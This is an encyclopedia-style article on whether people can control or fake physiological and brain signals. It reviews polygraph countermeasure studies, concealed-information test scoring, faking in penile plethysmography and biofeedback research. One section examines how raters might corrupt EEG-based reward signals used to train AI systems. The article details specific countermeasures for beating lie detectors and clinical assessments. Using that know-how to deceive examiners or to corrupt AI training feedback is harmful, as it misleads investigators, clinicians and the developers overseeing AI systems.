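# Voluntary control and faking of neural and physiological signals

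## What does it mean to control or fake a bodily or brain signal?

Voluntary control of a physiological signal is the ability to change, on purpose, what an instrument records from the body or brain. Psychological research on the electrical activity of the skin dates back to 1879, according to Posada-Quintero and Chon's *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* (2020). Police forces took an interest in such signals early in the twentieth century. Most people, including professionals, do no better than chance at spotting lies by watching and listening, as Ben-Shakhar noted in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012). The polygraph was appealing because people thought suspects could not control their sweating the way they control their words.

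Faking a signal means changing it deliberately so that whoever reads it draws a wrong conclusion. Lie-detection researchers use a broader term, *countermeasure*, for anything a person does on purpose to change what a physiological or brain-based test records. Physical countermeasures use small movements or self-inflicted pain, and mental ones use thought alone, such as silent arithmetic. People can also change a signal deliberately without deceiving anyone, as when patients in biofeedback training learn to slow their breathing or heart rate while watching it on a screen.

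### What the instruments record

Skin conductance measures how easily a small current passes through the skin, usually at the fingers or palm. Sweat rising in the ducts of the sweat glands makes the skin conduct better, and the glands in the hands respond more to psychological events than to heat. Their nerves belong to the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the organs and readies the body for action. The response is slow, typically starting 1 to 5 seconds after a stimulus and taking another 0.5 to 5 seconds to peak, according to Posada-Quintero and Chon. It is also nonspecific, because gross movement, muscle tension, emotion, fine motor control and attention all affect it through different brain pathways.

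The sympathetic and parasympathetic branches of the nervous system both act on the heart, whereas skin conductance depends on the sympathetic branch alone. *Cognitive Modulation of Psychophysical, Respiratory and Autonomic Responses to Cold Pressor Test* uses this difference to explain why heart rate and skin conductance can change separately. When something significant catches a person's attention, the heart typically slows between about 1 and 5 seconds after the event. Breathing differs from both because the brainstem keeps its rhythm going during sleep, but anyone can also control the muscles involved and deliberately alter their next breath. A resting breath takes roughly three to five seconds.

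EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The voltages come from large groups of neurons in the cortex acting together. They are measured in microvolts (millionths of a volt) and change within milliseconds. Background activity usually hides the response to a single event, so researchers average many recordings of the same kind of event to get an event-related potential (ERP). The two ERPs most relevant here are the P300 and the error-related potential (ErrP). In *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception*, the psychologist Rosenfeld (2019) defines the P300 as a positive deflection about 300 to 800 milliseconds after a rare and meaningful stimulus. The ErrP follows an error that a person makes or sees another agent make.

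fMRI and fNIRS measure brain activity at one remove, through the oxygen in the blood that flows to active tissue. fMRI needs a scanner and covers the whole brain; fNIRS shines light through the skull from sensors on the head and reaches only the outer cortex. The blood response lags behind the neurons and peaks around five or six seconds after a brief event, which puts both methods closer to skin conductance than to EEG in speed.

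### Three meanings of "involuntary"

People who call a signal involuntary may mean any of three things. The signal may be *unintended*, meaning it arises without any goal to produce it. It may be *unalterable*, meaning people who try to change it fail. Or it may be *untrainable*, meaning people still can't change it after practice, even with feedback.

Research on automatic behaviour distinguishes processes that are unintended from those that cannot be altered. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, defines control as having three parts: a person has a goal about a process, the desired state occurs, and the goal causes it to occur. The goal can be to start the process, which Moors calls control in the promoting sense (the everyday word is "intentional"), or to prevent, change or interrupt it, which is control in the counteracting sense. The definitions allow a person to have one kind of control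 without the other. For example, people don't intend most of the breaths they take, but they can choose to hold the next one.

Moors argues that the marks of automaticity need not occur together. Some theorists have assumed that they do, so that any process that starts without intention is also unconscious, effortless and impossible to stop. On her account, these marks describe the conditions under which a process occurs, not fixed properties of the process. *On Automaticity and Control*, a philosophy essay on the same question, similarly concludes that a process can be controlled in one feature and automatic in another. For instance, someone who decides to take a slow breath controls its length but does not choose which muscle fibres contract.

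Training needs a separate category because a person who cannot control a signal now might be able to after training. Moors counts a person's learning history among the factors that influence a process, and biofeedback depends on changing that history. *Integrated use of biofeedback and neurofeedback techniques in treating pathological conditions*, a narrative review, describes the main purpose of biofeedback as achieving voluntary control over involuntary physiological processes. This description makes sense if "involuntary" means that the process normally runs without intention, and perhaps that an untrained person cannot control it, but not if it means that the process is untrainable.

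The three claims also need different evidence. To show that a signal is unintended, an experimenter only has to record it from people who had no goal to produce it. To show that it is unalterable, the experimenter has to ask people to change it, give them a reason to try, and find that they can't. Untrainability takes longer to establish, because someone can always object that another method or more sessions would have worked. Repeated failures make success look less likely but don't prove it impossible, and one clear success would refute the claim. People can also succeed partly, so measuring how far, how reliably, and for how long a rater or a suspect can change a signal is often more informative than asking whether they can change it at all.

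### Why raising the wrong response can be enough

A large response means little by itself, because people differ in how much they sweat and how big their brain responses are, and the same person varies from hour to hour. Most tests therefore score the difference between a person's responses to a critical item and to comparison items.

In a concealed information test (CIT), the examiner checks whether someone reacts more strongly to a detail that only an involved person would know. The suspect sees or hears the true detail, called the probe, among plausible alternatives, called irrelevants. For example, the probe might be a stolen gold watch and the irrelevants a diamond ring and a pearl necklace. An innocent person would not know which item was stolen, so the watch should not stand out. The comparison question test (CQT), which American police have preferred, aims to detect lying by comparing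 reactions to questions about the offence with reactions to other uncomfortable questions. Ben-Shakhar, who favours the CIT, objects that no bodily response is specific to deception and that an honest suspect may also react strongly to being asked "Did you do it?".

Suppose a guilty person takes a CIT based on the P300. The numbers here are invented. The probe produces an average response of 10 microvolts and the irrelevants average 4, so the score is

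10 − 4 = 6 microvolts.

The person can attack this score from either end. Holding the response to the probe down to 5 microvolts would leave a difference of 1. So would leaving the probe response at 10 and raising the irrelevants to 9:

10 − 9 = 1 microvolt.

In the latter case, the brain's response to the probe is unchanged and still involuntary, but the test fails if a difference of 1 microvolt is too small to stand out from the ordinary variation between trials. This would be true even if nobody could suppress the P300.

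Rosenfeld writes that the P300 signalled "involuntary recognition" of a crime detail that participants denied knowing. The same review describes how participants defeated an older version of the test by making secret responses to the irrelevant items. These statements are compatible if "involuntary" means unintended. Whether people can also suppress the response to the probe, the crime detail itself, is disputed, and Rosenfeld doubts the reports that they can.

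Raising the comparison responses looks like the easier attack for most signals. Ben-Shakhar reports that countermeasures against the CIT worked best when people created or enhanced responses to the neutral items, for instance by biting their tongue or recalling an exciting memory. One possible reason is that the anatomy of skin conductance allows many things to set off a response, so people have many ways to produce one. A guilty suspect also knows which responses to raise, because they recognise the probe and can treat every other item as a comparison.

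Raising the response to only one irrelevant has a limited effect. If four irrelevants each produce 4 microvolts and the person raises one of them to 9, the average rises only to 5.25 and the difference is still 4.75. How much a trick achieves depends on how the examiner combines the responses, which is one reason researchers have been able to redesign some tests to make them harder to beat.

A *decoder*, a statistical model that turns recorded signals into a label or a score, still makes this comparison, but less visibly. The researcher fits the decoder to labelled examples, such as EEG recorded when people did and did not see an error. The decoder then scores each new recording by how closely it resembles one group or the other. To mislead the decoder, a person has to produce a recording that it places in the wrong group, but they don't necessarily have to eliminate their natural response.

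### Four routes to a changed recording

*Direct control* means changing a signal at will without using some other activity to do it, the way a person lifts a finger. People can control their breathing this way. They appear unable to do so with most of the other signals, but the pupil of the eye shows how hard this can be to settle. The standard view was that nobody could control the pupil's muscles directly and that people who seemed to do so relied on tricks. Eberhardt, Grön and colleagues (2021), in *Direct voluntary control of pupil constriction and dilation*, then described D.W., a 23-year-old student who could widen his pupil by about 0.8 millimetres and narrow it by about 2.4 millimetres on command, while chatting. He had noticed the ability at around sixteen, after long sessions of computer games, and had practised by trying to make himself see double.

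Eberhardt and colleagues tested whether D.W. was using a known trick to change his pupil size. Pupils narrow in bright light and when the eyes focus on something near, and they widen with arousal and mental effort, so the researchers compared D.W.'s changes on command with his responses to each of these. They also recorded his skin conductance as a check on arousal. None of the tricks explained the changes. Even with his eye focused as near as it would go, he could narrow the pupil further and gain more than 6 dioptres of sharpness. The researchers conclude that the evidence so far suggests direct control. D.W. is only one man, and it is difficult to rule out every hidden strategy, but his case is a reason not to call direct control impossible.

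*Indirect control* works through something the person can already do: move, change their breathing, hold an image in mind, or shift their attention. Pupil size is easy to change this way. Eberhardt and colleagues cite experiments in which people narrowed their pupils by imagining the sun and widened them by doing mental arithmetic. In *Modulating cortical excitability and cortical arousal by pupil self-regulation*, participants received a list of such strategies and tried them over three sessions while a screen showed feedback on their pupil size. People can also change their heart rhythm indirectly. In *Respiratory sinus arrhythmia during biofeedback is linked to persistent improvements in attention*, trainees with biofeedback increased the rise and fall of heart rate that accompanies each breath, and slower breathing and a lower heart rate accounted for most of the increase. The trainees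 had learned little direct control over their hearts, though this makes no practical difference to someone who sees only the heart trace.

*Contamination* changes the recording without changing the process the researcher wants to measure. The eyeball carries a standing voltage, so a blink or a glance can add 100 microvolts at the electrodes near the eyes, many times the size of a typical P300. Clenching the jaw adds a lot of muscle activity to the EEG. Head movement spoils fMRI images, and movement at the electrodes distorts skin conductance, which is partly why researchers ignore skin responses below about 0.04 or 0.05 microsiemens (the unit of conductance). Contamination can closely resemble indirect control. Biting the tongue produces a real skin response by causing pain, whereas tugging the electrode cable produces a false one. The difference matters for defence because software can filter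 out or flag many artefacts, but a real response from the sweat glands contains no artefact to remove.

*Learned control without a reportable strategy* is the least familiar route. In neurofeedback, people see or hear a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. A trainee told only to make a disc on the screen grow may get better at it over several sessions and still have no idea how they do it. Whether this counts as voluntary depends on the definition. Some theorists require consciousness for true control, but Moors's three ingredients do not include it. By her definition, the trainee controls the disc, since they have a goal about it and that goal brings about the result. It is less clear that they control the brain pattern behind the disc, because they may have no goal about that pattern and may not know it exists. The trainee isn't faking anything, although training has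 changed their brain signal.

### Brain signals as feedback for AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on a reward derived from human judgements of its behaviour. The person who supplies those judgements, the *rater*, usually presses a button or picks the better of two outputs. In a *neural feedback channel*, the rater watches the system while a decoder turns their brain signals into the reward. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, propose such a channel for a robot arm, in which the reward falls as the decoder's estimate of the probability that the observer's EEG contains an ErrP rises. They find ErrPs attractive because these signals are "automatically and involuntarily generated", so the system can collect evaluations without interrupting the task or burdening the rater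 with constant decisions. This convenience only requires ErrPs to be unintended. For the channel to be proof against dishonest raters, they must also be unable to alter their ErrPs or the decoder's reading of them. Whether ErrPs can be trained matters too if raters work with the system for long periods, because seeing its behaviour change in response to their brain activity gives them a form of feedback. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether raters could alter or train the signal. They replayed EEG from an existing dataset to a simulated robot, so no rater could influence the reward on purpose or learn from what the robot did.

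## Can people beat a polygraph?

Polygraph researchers have asked people to change their signals, given them a reason to try, and counted how many succeeded, which Kim and colleagues did not do with ErrPs. In these experiments, about half of the guilty participants trained in countermeasures passed, while those who improvised gained no measurable advantage. It is much less clear how well either result holds for real suspects or spies.

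A polygraph records several bodily signals at once, which researchers call channels. In a typical set-up, sensors around the chest and abdomen track breathing, electrodes on two fingers measure skin conductance, a cuff on the upper arm records changes in blood pressure, and a light sensor on the thumb measures blood flow.

### How examiners score the two tests

The theory behind the CQT is that a guilty person will react more to the relevant questions, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?", and an innocent person more to the comparison questions, such as "Have you ever taken something that didn't belong to you?" On the seven-point scale that American government examiners use, the examiner compares the two reactions in each channel, scores the difference from −3 to +3, with negative scores when the relevant question drew the stronger reaction, and adds up the scores. Under a common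 rule, a total of −6 or lower counts as deceptive, +6 or higher as truthful, and anything between as inconclusive.

Suppose a guilty person gets −1 on twelve comparisons and 0 on the rest, for a total of −12. If they raise their reactions to the comparison questions to match those to the relevant questions, the total becomes 0, which is inconclusive. To pass, they have to react clearly more strongly to the comparison questions. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) likewise say in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* that reacting strongly to everything, or to nothing, produces an inconclusive result at worst.

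A guilty person needs to do less to beat the CIT, because the examiner is looking for a probe that stands out. The psychologist David Lykken devised a scoring method for skin conductance in which a question earns 2 points if the probe draws the largest response, 1 point if it draws the second largest, and 0 otherwise, so the maximum for six questions is 12. If the details of the crime have not leaked, an innocent person's largest response falls on the probe only by chance. Ben-Shakhar explains that the probability of a false alarm therefore depends only on the number of questions and alternatives. With five items per question, the probability that an innocent person responds most to the probe on at least four of six questions is about 1.7 percent.

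A guilty person whose probe draws the largest response on every question scores 12. If one irrelevant on each question draws a larger response than the probe, the probe ranks second and the total falls to 6. This loss is much bigger than in the earlier P300 example, where the examiner averaged the irrelevants. An innocent person cannot do this in a CIT, but in a CQT they can also try to react more to the comparison questions.

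### What trained people achieved

In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) gave a CQT to 120 people from the general community, of whom 100 had carried out a mock crime and 20 were innocent. The researchers trained 80 of the guilty participants to do one of three things during the comparison questions: press their toes to the floor, bite their tongue, or count backward by seven. The other 20 had no training.

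About half of the trained participants beat the polygraph. Silent arithmetic, which involves no movement for an examiner to see, worked as well as the physical methods. The countermeasures had their strongest effects on the cardiovascular channels and were difficult to detect, either by observation or with instruments.

Two earlier experiments by Honts and his collaborators, in 1985 and 1987, tested physical countermeasures against the CQT. Research assistants gave the guilty participants coaching meant to resemble what a hostile intelligence service might give its agents. In a 2001 summary of this work, Honts and colleagues wrote that about half of those who received expert training succeeded. The training was very short, so the figure does not show what longer preparation might achieve.

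The CIT is also vulnerable to countermeasures. *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (Honts, Devitt and colleagues, 1996) reports a mock-crime experiment with 40 people that used standard field techniques and offered money for a truthful result. The researchers explained the test to some of the guilty participants and trained them either to press their toes to the floor or to count backward by sevens. Both techniques reduced the test's accuracy, toe-pressing more than counting. The researchers concluded that the CIT has "no special immunity" to countermeasures.

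These results come mostly from one group of researchers, and most of the experiments measured only whether people passed. The 1985 and 1987 studies, for instance, did not establish whether pain or muscle tension increased reactions to the comparison questions. In a 1986 study, Honts examined responses to individual questions and found some evidence that countermeasures can enlarge them. The proposed mechanism is plausible and follows from how examiners score the tests, but there is less evidence for it than for the finding that trained people pass.

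### What people try without training

Many guilty participants try countermeasures even if nobody has suggested them. Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, studied 65 people from four mock-crime experiments and found that 60 percent of the guilty ones had attempted a countermeasure. Most commonly, they tried to relax or to control their breathing. Evaluators who scored the charts independently were right about 80 percent of participants, wrong about 3 percent and undecided about 17 percent. The attempts had no detectable effect on the outcomes, and none of the guilty participants who made one got a truthful result.

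The 2001 study repeated this with 192 people who answered a newspaper advertisement, half of whom stole an envelope containing a dollar. Nearly 90 percent of the guilty participants said afterwards that they had tried at least one countermeasure. Mental efforts were by far the most common. Some told themselves they hadn't really stolen anything because the researchers had told them to take the money, and others imagined they were somewhere else. Their scores did not differ reliably from those of guilty participants who had tried nothing.

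This comparison is weak, however, because 86 of the 96 guilty participants tried something, leaving only 10 to compare them with. With so few people, a modest benefit could easily be missed. The 1988 result supports the same conclusion, so together the two studies make a large benefit unlikely, but they cannot rule out a small one.

The failure is probably due to the methods people choose. Relaxing or drifting off mentally affects the whole examination, including the comparison questions, so it does not reverse the difference that the examiner scores. Trying to stay calm during the relevant questions would be better targeted, but it requires holding down a response, which many people in the field believe doesn't work. Trained participants learned when to act as well as what to do.

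Information alone also seems less useful than coaching. Honts and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Rovner in which detailed information about the CQT and possible countermeasures, without expert training, had no effect. Honts and Alloway (2007), in *Information does not affect the validity of a comparison question test*, reached the same conclusion after such advice had appeared on the internet. They used the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, a version of the CQT in which the examiner tells people to lie to the comparison questions. Lykken disagreed, saying he had given information to an inmate in Ohio who then enabled other inmates to beat the prison's polygraph easily. His anecdote lacks the experiments' controls, but the inmates had something real to lose.

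Innocent people also try countermeasures. In the 2001 study, 44 of the 96 innocent participants did, and this appeared to hurt their scores. They averaged −3.91, while innocent participants who tried nothing averaged +4.55, on the truthful side of zero. Participants chose for themselves whether to use countermeasures, so the attempts may not account for the whole difference. Perhaps the people who felt they had to do something were those already reacting strongly to the accusation.

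### Can examiners tell?

Three instructors from the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute, which trained federal examiners, could not identify countermeasures from polygraph charts when Honts and colleagues tested them, although examiners commonly say they can spot countermeasures from the charts or a person's behaviour. The instructors read the charts of all 192 participants and rated from 1 to 7 how likely each person was to have used countermeasures. Their ratings had an average correlation of −0.01 with what the participants reported doing, which is effectively no relationship. The instructors also agreed little with one another, with an average correlation of 0.27.

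The researchers then treated any rating above 4 as a judgement that the person had used countermeasures. The three instructors made only 44 such judgements, though 130 of the participants had tried countermeasures. Nearly half of the 44 were about innocent people. In a 1999 Ohio court case, a police examiner had testified that a countermeasure is "only done for one reason, and that's to cover deception". These results undermine that inference because the instructors' suspicions were unrelated to actual use, and actual use was common among the innocent.

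Examiners' ability to spot *effective* countermeasures might be a fairer test, since a useless attempt may leave no trace on the chart. Studies of trained participants are more relevant here, and most of them also found that examiners did poorly. The 1987 experiment, an early exception, recorded the electrical activity of the muscles and suggested that physical countermeasures could be detected. A 1990 study by Raskin and Kircher also gave some evidence that sensors can pick up specific movements. However, a motion sensor in the chair can't detect mental countermeasures such as silently counting backward.

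### Why some channels are harder to fake

Skin conductance is the easiest autonomic channel to distort in most CIT studies. *Psychophysiological detection through the guilty knowledge technique* (Ben-Shakhar and Dolev, 1996) compared innocent people with three guilty groups. One guilty group had no countermeasure instructions. The other two learned to recall emotional events from their own lives, and imagine reliving them, while the examiner presented the irrelevant items. One of these two groups could also practise. Both countermeasure groups were significantly harder to detect from skin conductance, and practice made no difference.

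Detection from breathing still worked, and the emotional memories had no effect on it. Ben-Shakhar and Dolev measured respiration line length, the length of the line that a breathing trace draws over a fixed period. People tend to breathe more slowly or shallowly when they recognise a probe, which makes the line shorter. In the 1996 experiment by Honts, Devitt and colleagues, countermeasures also weakened detection from the skin but not from breathing.

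This is surprising, because breathing is the one polygraph signal that people can control directly. One explanation, from klein Selle, Verschuere and colleagues in *Orienting versus inhibition in the Concealed Information Test*, is that skin conductance reflects *orienting*, the automatic turning of attention to something significant, while breathing and heart rate reflect *arousal inhibition*, the effort to hold down one's own excitement. On this account, an exciting memory gives a guilty person something significant to attend to during an irrelevant item, so the skin responds. But it gives them no reason to suppress their arousal, so their breathing doesn't change as it does for the probe.

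A preregistered experiment, *The Effects of Mental Countermeasures on Psychophysiological Memory Detection* (2023), tested this account by aiming a separate countermeasure at each process. The classical kind, aimed at orienting, reduced the difference in skin conductance between probes and irrelevants, but a new kind, aimed at inhibition, had no effect on breathing or heart rate. The researchers suggest that guilty people may be unable to block an instinctive drive to inhibit their arousal, and they recommend measuring breathing and heart rate when an examiner suspects countermeasures. The evidence for this inability is limited, though, because the experiment tested only one technique aimed at inhibition, and another might work.

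The ranking of the channels is mostly the same in other CIT experiments, but the results differ on which methods work. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019) reviews several of these experiments, including the first published study, which found that countermeasures had no effect on skin responses. In Elaad and Ben-Shakhar's *Countering countermeasures in the concealed information test using covert respiration measures*, 64 people took a test with extra breathing sensors hidden in the seat and back of the chair. Physical countermeasures reduced detection from skin conductance and had relatively little effect on breathing and finger pulse, but skin conductance remained effective against mental countermeasures. In *Influence of countermeasures on the validity of the Concealed Information Test*, 60 people committed a mock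 crime and were tested with or without countermeasures. Skin conductance was again more susceptible than breathing or the slowing of the heart.

According to Elaad and Zvi, guilty participants who used countermeasures still reacted more to the probes than uninformed innocent people did in all of these studies, but the countermeasures shrank the difference. Whether a person passes then depends on where the examiner sets the cutoff.

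An examiner can't just drop skin conductance and rely on the channels that are harder to fake, because skin conductance is also the most informative channel when people aren't using countermeasures. Elaad and Zvi cite a meta-analysis of laboratory CITs in which guilty and innocent people differed by 1.55 standard deviations on skin conductance, 1.11 on respiration line length and 0.89 on heart rate. Ben-Shakhar reports that combining the channels works better than using the best one alone. Combining them also limits the damage from a countermeasure.

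To see how, take these three figures as one guilty person's scores, purely for illustration. The average is

(1.55 + 1.11 + 0.89) / 3 ≈ 1.18.

If a countermeasure wipes out the skin response and leaves the others alone, the average becomes

(0 + 1.11 + 0.89) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

A test based on skin conductance alone would have nothing left to detect, while the combined test would keep more than half of its signal. To beat the combined test, the person would need a second technique for breathing and the heart, and have to use both at the right moments without one interfering with the other. A mismatch between the channels could alert the examiner, because an innocent person wouldn't show a consistent breathing response to the probe.

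Extra channels help only if a single action doesn't move all of them. In the 1994 CQT experiment, the countermeasures affected the cardiovascular channels most, which doesn't fit the pattern from the CIT. The difference may depend on which cardiovascular measure the examiner uses, since the tests record and score different things, and both muscle tension and hard mental arithmetic can raise blood pressure. The breathing results don't show that breathing resists every countermeasure, because the experiments mostly tested thoughts and small movements aimed at irrelevant items, rather than deliberate changes in breathing at chosen moments. Guilty participants in the 2001 study reported altering their breathing, with no apparent benefit, but nobody had taught them when to do it.

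### The National Research Council's judgement

The most thorough independent review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written for the US government with employee screening mainly in mind. The review committee gathered 52 sets of laboratory data covering 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy was 0.86 on an index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The committee described all of these examinees as "untrained in countermeasures".

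The committee accepted that some countermeasures that are fairly easy to learn can make a deceptive person appear truthful, at least in the laboratory. It saw no reason in basic physiology to think that only the known methods work, since people can gain some conscious control over a wide range of bodily responses. It also noted that researchers had not tried several methods, including biofeedback. It concluded that the research "does not engender confidence" that results will hold up when people who pose major security threats use countermeasures.

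The committee also criticised the evidence that countermeasures work. Most of the studies showing large effects came from Honts and his collaborators, and the committee wanted independent laboratories to confirm them. It knew of no published research on highly motivated people with extensive training, and none in settings where examiners systematically tried to detect and deter countermeasures. It therefore regarded claims that anyone can easily learn to beat a trained examiner as unproven. The committee thought it very likely that particular countermeasures produce recognisable physiological patterns, but it found no sign that anyone had tried to identify them.

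In the 2001 study, published in the American Polygraph Association's own journal, Honts and colleagues presented the results as support for continuing to use the test. They argued that the only demonstrated threat comes from hands-on training by an expert. Ordinary criminal suspects rarely get such training, so anyone relying on a polygraph result should ask how likely it is that the person tested had it. Honts and colleagues also advised examiners to abandon the traditional practice of treating signs of a countermeasure as proof of lying. In 2007, Honts and Alloway found that information does not affect the test's validity, which gave their argument some further support.

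Both sides accept that short training can work, and the National Research Council did not claim that improvised attempts succeed. They disagree mainly about whom the test is meant to catch. The argument that examinees lack access to training is reasonable for a suspect in an ordinary theft. It is much weaker for an agency looking for spies, because a foreign intelligence service has good reason to train its agents and can spend months doing so.

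Even perfect detection of countermeasures wouldn't reliably identify spies in employee screening. Spies are so rare that almost everyone caught would be innocent of spying and using countermeasures only because they feared a false result. Several agencies told the committee that employees judged to be using countermeasures may face the same consequences as those who fail the test.

### From a staged theft to a real examination

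The stakes in these experiments are tiny. Participants in the 2001 study earned 15 dollars an hour, plus a one-dollar bonus for convincing the examiner, while a real suspect may face prison. Of the laboratory studies of specific incidents that the National Research Council reviewed, only one had consequences that mattered to participants outside the polygraph room, and that study was too small to be useful.

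In theory, higher stakes could push the results either way. A guilty person with more to lose may react more strongly to the relevant question, so a countermeasure would have to be stronger to overcome that reaction. An innocent person may also react more strongly, out of fear of a false accusation. Ben-Shakhar reviews some evidence for the CIT. In laboratory studies, skin conductance differences averaged 1.89 standard deviations when people had an incentive or an instruction to avoid detection, compared with 1.45 when motivation was low. Two experiments that put participants under considerable stress during the test found no effect on detection. These findings suggest that anxiety alone won't help a guilty suspect avoid detection. But the participants were reacting naturally, so the findings don't show whether someone under the same stress could still use a countermeasure such as counting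 backward by sevens on cue.

The CIT also performs less well under realistic conditions. Carmel, Dayan and colleagues, in *Estimating the Validity of the Guilty Knowledge Test From Simulated Experiments*, compared the standard mock crime with a more realistic version and got weaker results with the realistic one. In two field studies of Israeli police cases, which Ben-Shakhar also describes, the CIT missed 42 percent and 20 percent of guilty suspects, far more than in laboratory studies. False alarms stayed low, at 2 and 5 percent. To explain the misses, Ben-Shakhar points out that the examiners asked an average of only about two questions and ran the CIT straight after a CQT, when the suspects' responses may already have worn down. Some of the missed suspects might have used countermeasures, but we can't tell from these studies.

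Mock crimes also make countermeasures easier because researchers usually tell participants exactly what to do and on which items. Elaad and Zvi instead let 120 guilty participants decide how often to use a countermeasure. Unusually, the countermeasure was open. Participants answered "yes" to an irrelevant item as if it were the true detail. People who scored higher on narcissism, or who rated themselves as good liars, did this more often. Results conflicted on whether frequent use changed the bodily responses. An open countermeasure is a poor model of a hidden one, but the experiment shows that people given the same opportunity differ in how often they use it.

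Real examinees have more time to practise than laboratory volunteers, possibly a coach, and a much stronger reason to succeed. But they also face an experienced interrogator who may be looking for countermeasures and can still draw out a confession whatever the charts look like. In security screening, the relevant questions are often as general as the comparison questions, so examinees may find it hard to know which reactions to raise. The laboratory success rate of about half could therefore be too high or too low for real examinations, and the National Research Council declined to say which.

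## Can people fake bodily signs of arousal, interest or recognition?

Clinicians and researchers also use bodily signals as evidence of what a person likes, feels or recognises, often because they don't trust what the person tells them. People can fake several of these signals to some degree. Sometimes a good instruction is enough, but in other cases people improve markedly only once they can see a measure of their performance.

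Sexual arousal in men is the longest-studied example. In penile plethysmography, also called phallometry, a man wears a thin, mercury-filled rubber loop around his penis. As the penis swells, the loop stretches, which changes its electrical resistance. As with the polygraph, the examiner compares responses to different kinds of material. Clinicians have used the test with sex offenders, some of whom deny preferences that their histories suggest.

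### Suppressing and feigning sexual arousal

Laws and Rubin (1969), in *Instructional control of an autonomic sexual response*, showed erotic films to seven men, four of whom developed full erections. When the researchers told the men to inhibit their erections during films that had produced them before, every participant reduced his erection by at least 50 percent. To keep their eyes on the screen, the men had to press a button whenever a light appeared at its top or bottom edge. They said they had distracted themselves with tasks such as mental arithmetic. Quinsey and Chaplin report in *Preventing Faking in Phallometric Assessments of Sexual Preference* that the men were less successful at producing an erection on instruction without a film.

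A man can watch for a light without following the film, so in 1971 Henson and Rubin asked men to describe the film aloud as it played. The men could still inhibit their erections, though neither they nor the experimenters could explain how. Observers who heard the recordings couldn't tell which descriptions came from men who were inhibiting their erections. But describing the film weakened erections even when the men hadn't been asked to inhibit them, so the task may have been another distraction.

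Quinsey and Chaplin designed a task that required attention to the sexual content. Sixteen men listened to recorded stories, each about 100 seconds long, and pressed one button whenever a story described sex and another whenever it described violence. All had shown ordinary preferences in a first session. The researchers then asked them to appear aroused by rape and non-sexual violence but not by consenting sex, and offered double pay for success. They also suggested that the men ignore the story and think of something exciting or dull instead, as needed.

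Fifteen of the 16 men significantly changed their responses in the requested direction without the buttons, but only two clearly did so with them, and two more came close. The two who clearly succeeded were hearing the stories for the fourth time. One had memorised them well enough to press the buttons without listening closely, and the other knew what was coming and blocked it out. One of the two who came close had found a small nail in the button board and jammed his finger into it during the consenting stories. The other was a trained pilot who said he was used to doing two things at once.

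The task seems to work by taking up the attention that a private fantasy needs, which would explain why it failed with men who knew the stories well. Men being tested again would have the same advantage if a clinic reused its recordings. Quinsey and Chaplin also reported that some patients in their institution had advised others to use the same strategies the researchers had coached.

Later tests of such tasks gave mixed results. Harris, Rice and colleagues (1999) tested 38 rapists with and without the button task, and the task made it easier to distinguish them from men who had not committed sex offences. The task may have stopped some of the rapists from faking, but the researchers did not instruct anyone to fake, and they took the comparison men from an earlier study. *Voluntary control of penile tumescence* reports a more direct test with 32 heterosexual men and a follow-up with 11 homosexual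 men. A different attention task, in which the men had to detect signals, did not significantly reduce their ability to fake, although it appeared to weaken their erections when they were responding normally. Offering an incentive made no difference. The researchers suggest that intensive mental work may even make faking easier.

Men also seem to find it harder to increase arousal than to suppress it. In *Voluntary Control of Penile Tumescence Among Homosexual and Heterosexual Subjects*, Adams, Motsinger and colleagues (1992) asked 12 heterosexual and 12 homosexual men to imitate the opposite preference. Both groups reduced their responses to the material they preferred by about 37 percent, but neither significantly increased its response to the other material. In Quinsey and Chaplin's experiment, however, men did raise their responses to rape and violence. This may be because Quinsey and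 Chaplin had suggested using fantasies, whereas Adams and colleagues told the men to look and listen carefully because they would have to describe the material afterwards. The men in the Adams study remembered as many details when faking as when responding normally, so a memory test would not have revealed the faking.

Men in these experiments repeatedly suppressed their responses, although many people in the polygraph field believe that examinees cannot do this. Timing probably explains much of the difference. An erection builds gradually and depends on continued attention to the material, so a man has time to think about something else. A skin response starts within seconds of a question, which a suspect cannot avoid hearing.

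Some people control their sexual arousal better than others. Beck and Baldwin (1994), in *Instructional control of female sexual responding*, asked women to suppress their arousal and found that those who succeeded were more likely to report using at least two mental strategies. Live Science described a University of British Columbia experiment in which men tried to control their responses to erotic and funny videos. Most could regulate their sexual arousal to some degree, and those who did it best were also better at controlling their other emotions.

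### Miller, DiCara and the paralysed rats

A man who does arithmetic to lose an erection is controlling it indirectly, through his thoughts. In the late 1960s, Neal Miller and Leo DiCara, at Rockefeller University in New York, ran experiments on rats that seemed to show that an animal could learn to control its heart directly. They were challenging the assumption of many psychologists that reward could train the muscles used for movement but not responses of the autonomic nervous system.

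A rat rewarded for a faster heartbeat can speed up its heart by struggling or breathing harder, so the researchers had to rule out movement. They paralysed the rats with curare, a drug that stops nerves from activating the muscles used for movement, and kept them alive on a ventilator. A paralysed rat can't eat, so the reward was electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats received it when their hearts sped up and others when their hearts slowed. If the stimulation alone had affected the heart, both groups should have changed in the same direction.

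Miller and DiCara reported changes of about 20 percent in each direction. They also reported that rats could learn to widen the blood vessels in one ear more than in the other, which seemed too specific to come from a general change in arousal. These claims encouraged early interest in biofeedback as a medical treatment.

In the early 1970s, Miller's laboratory and others could no longer reproduce the large changes. Miller and his colleague Barry Dworkin spent years trying, and in 1986 they published their failure to do so. The original results have no accepted explanation. The failed replications removed what had looked like the best evidence that animals can learn direct control of the heart, but they don't prove that animals can't.

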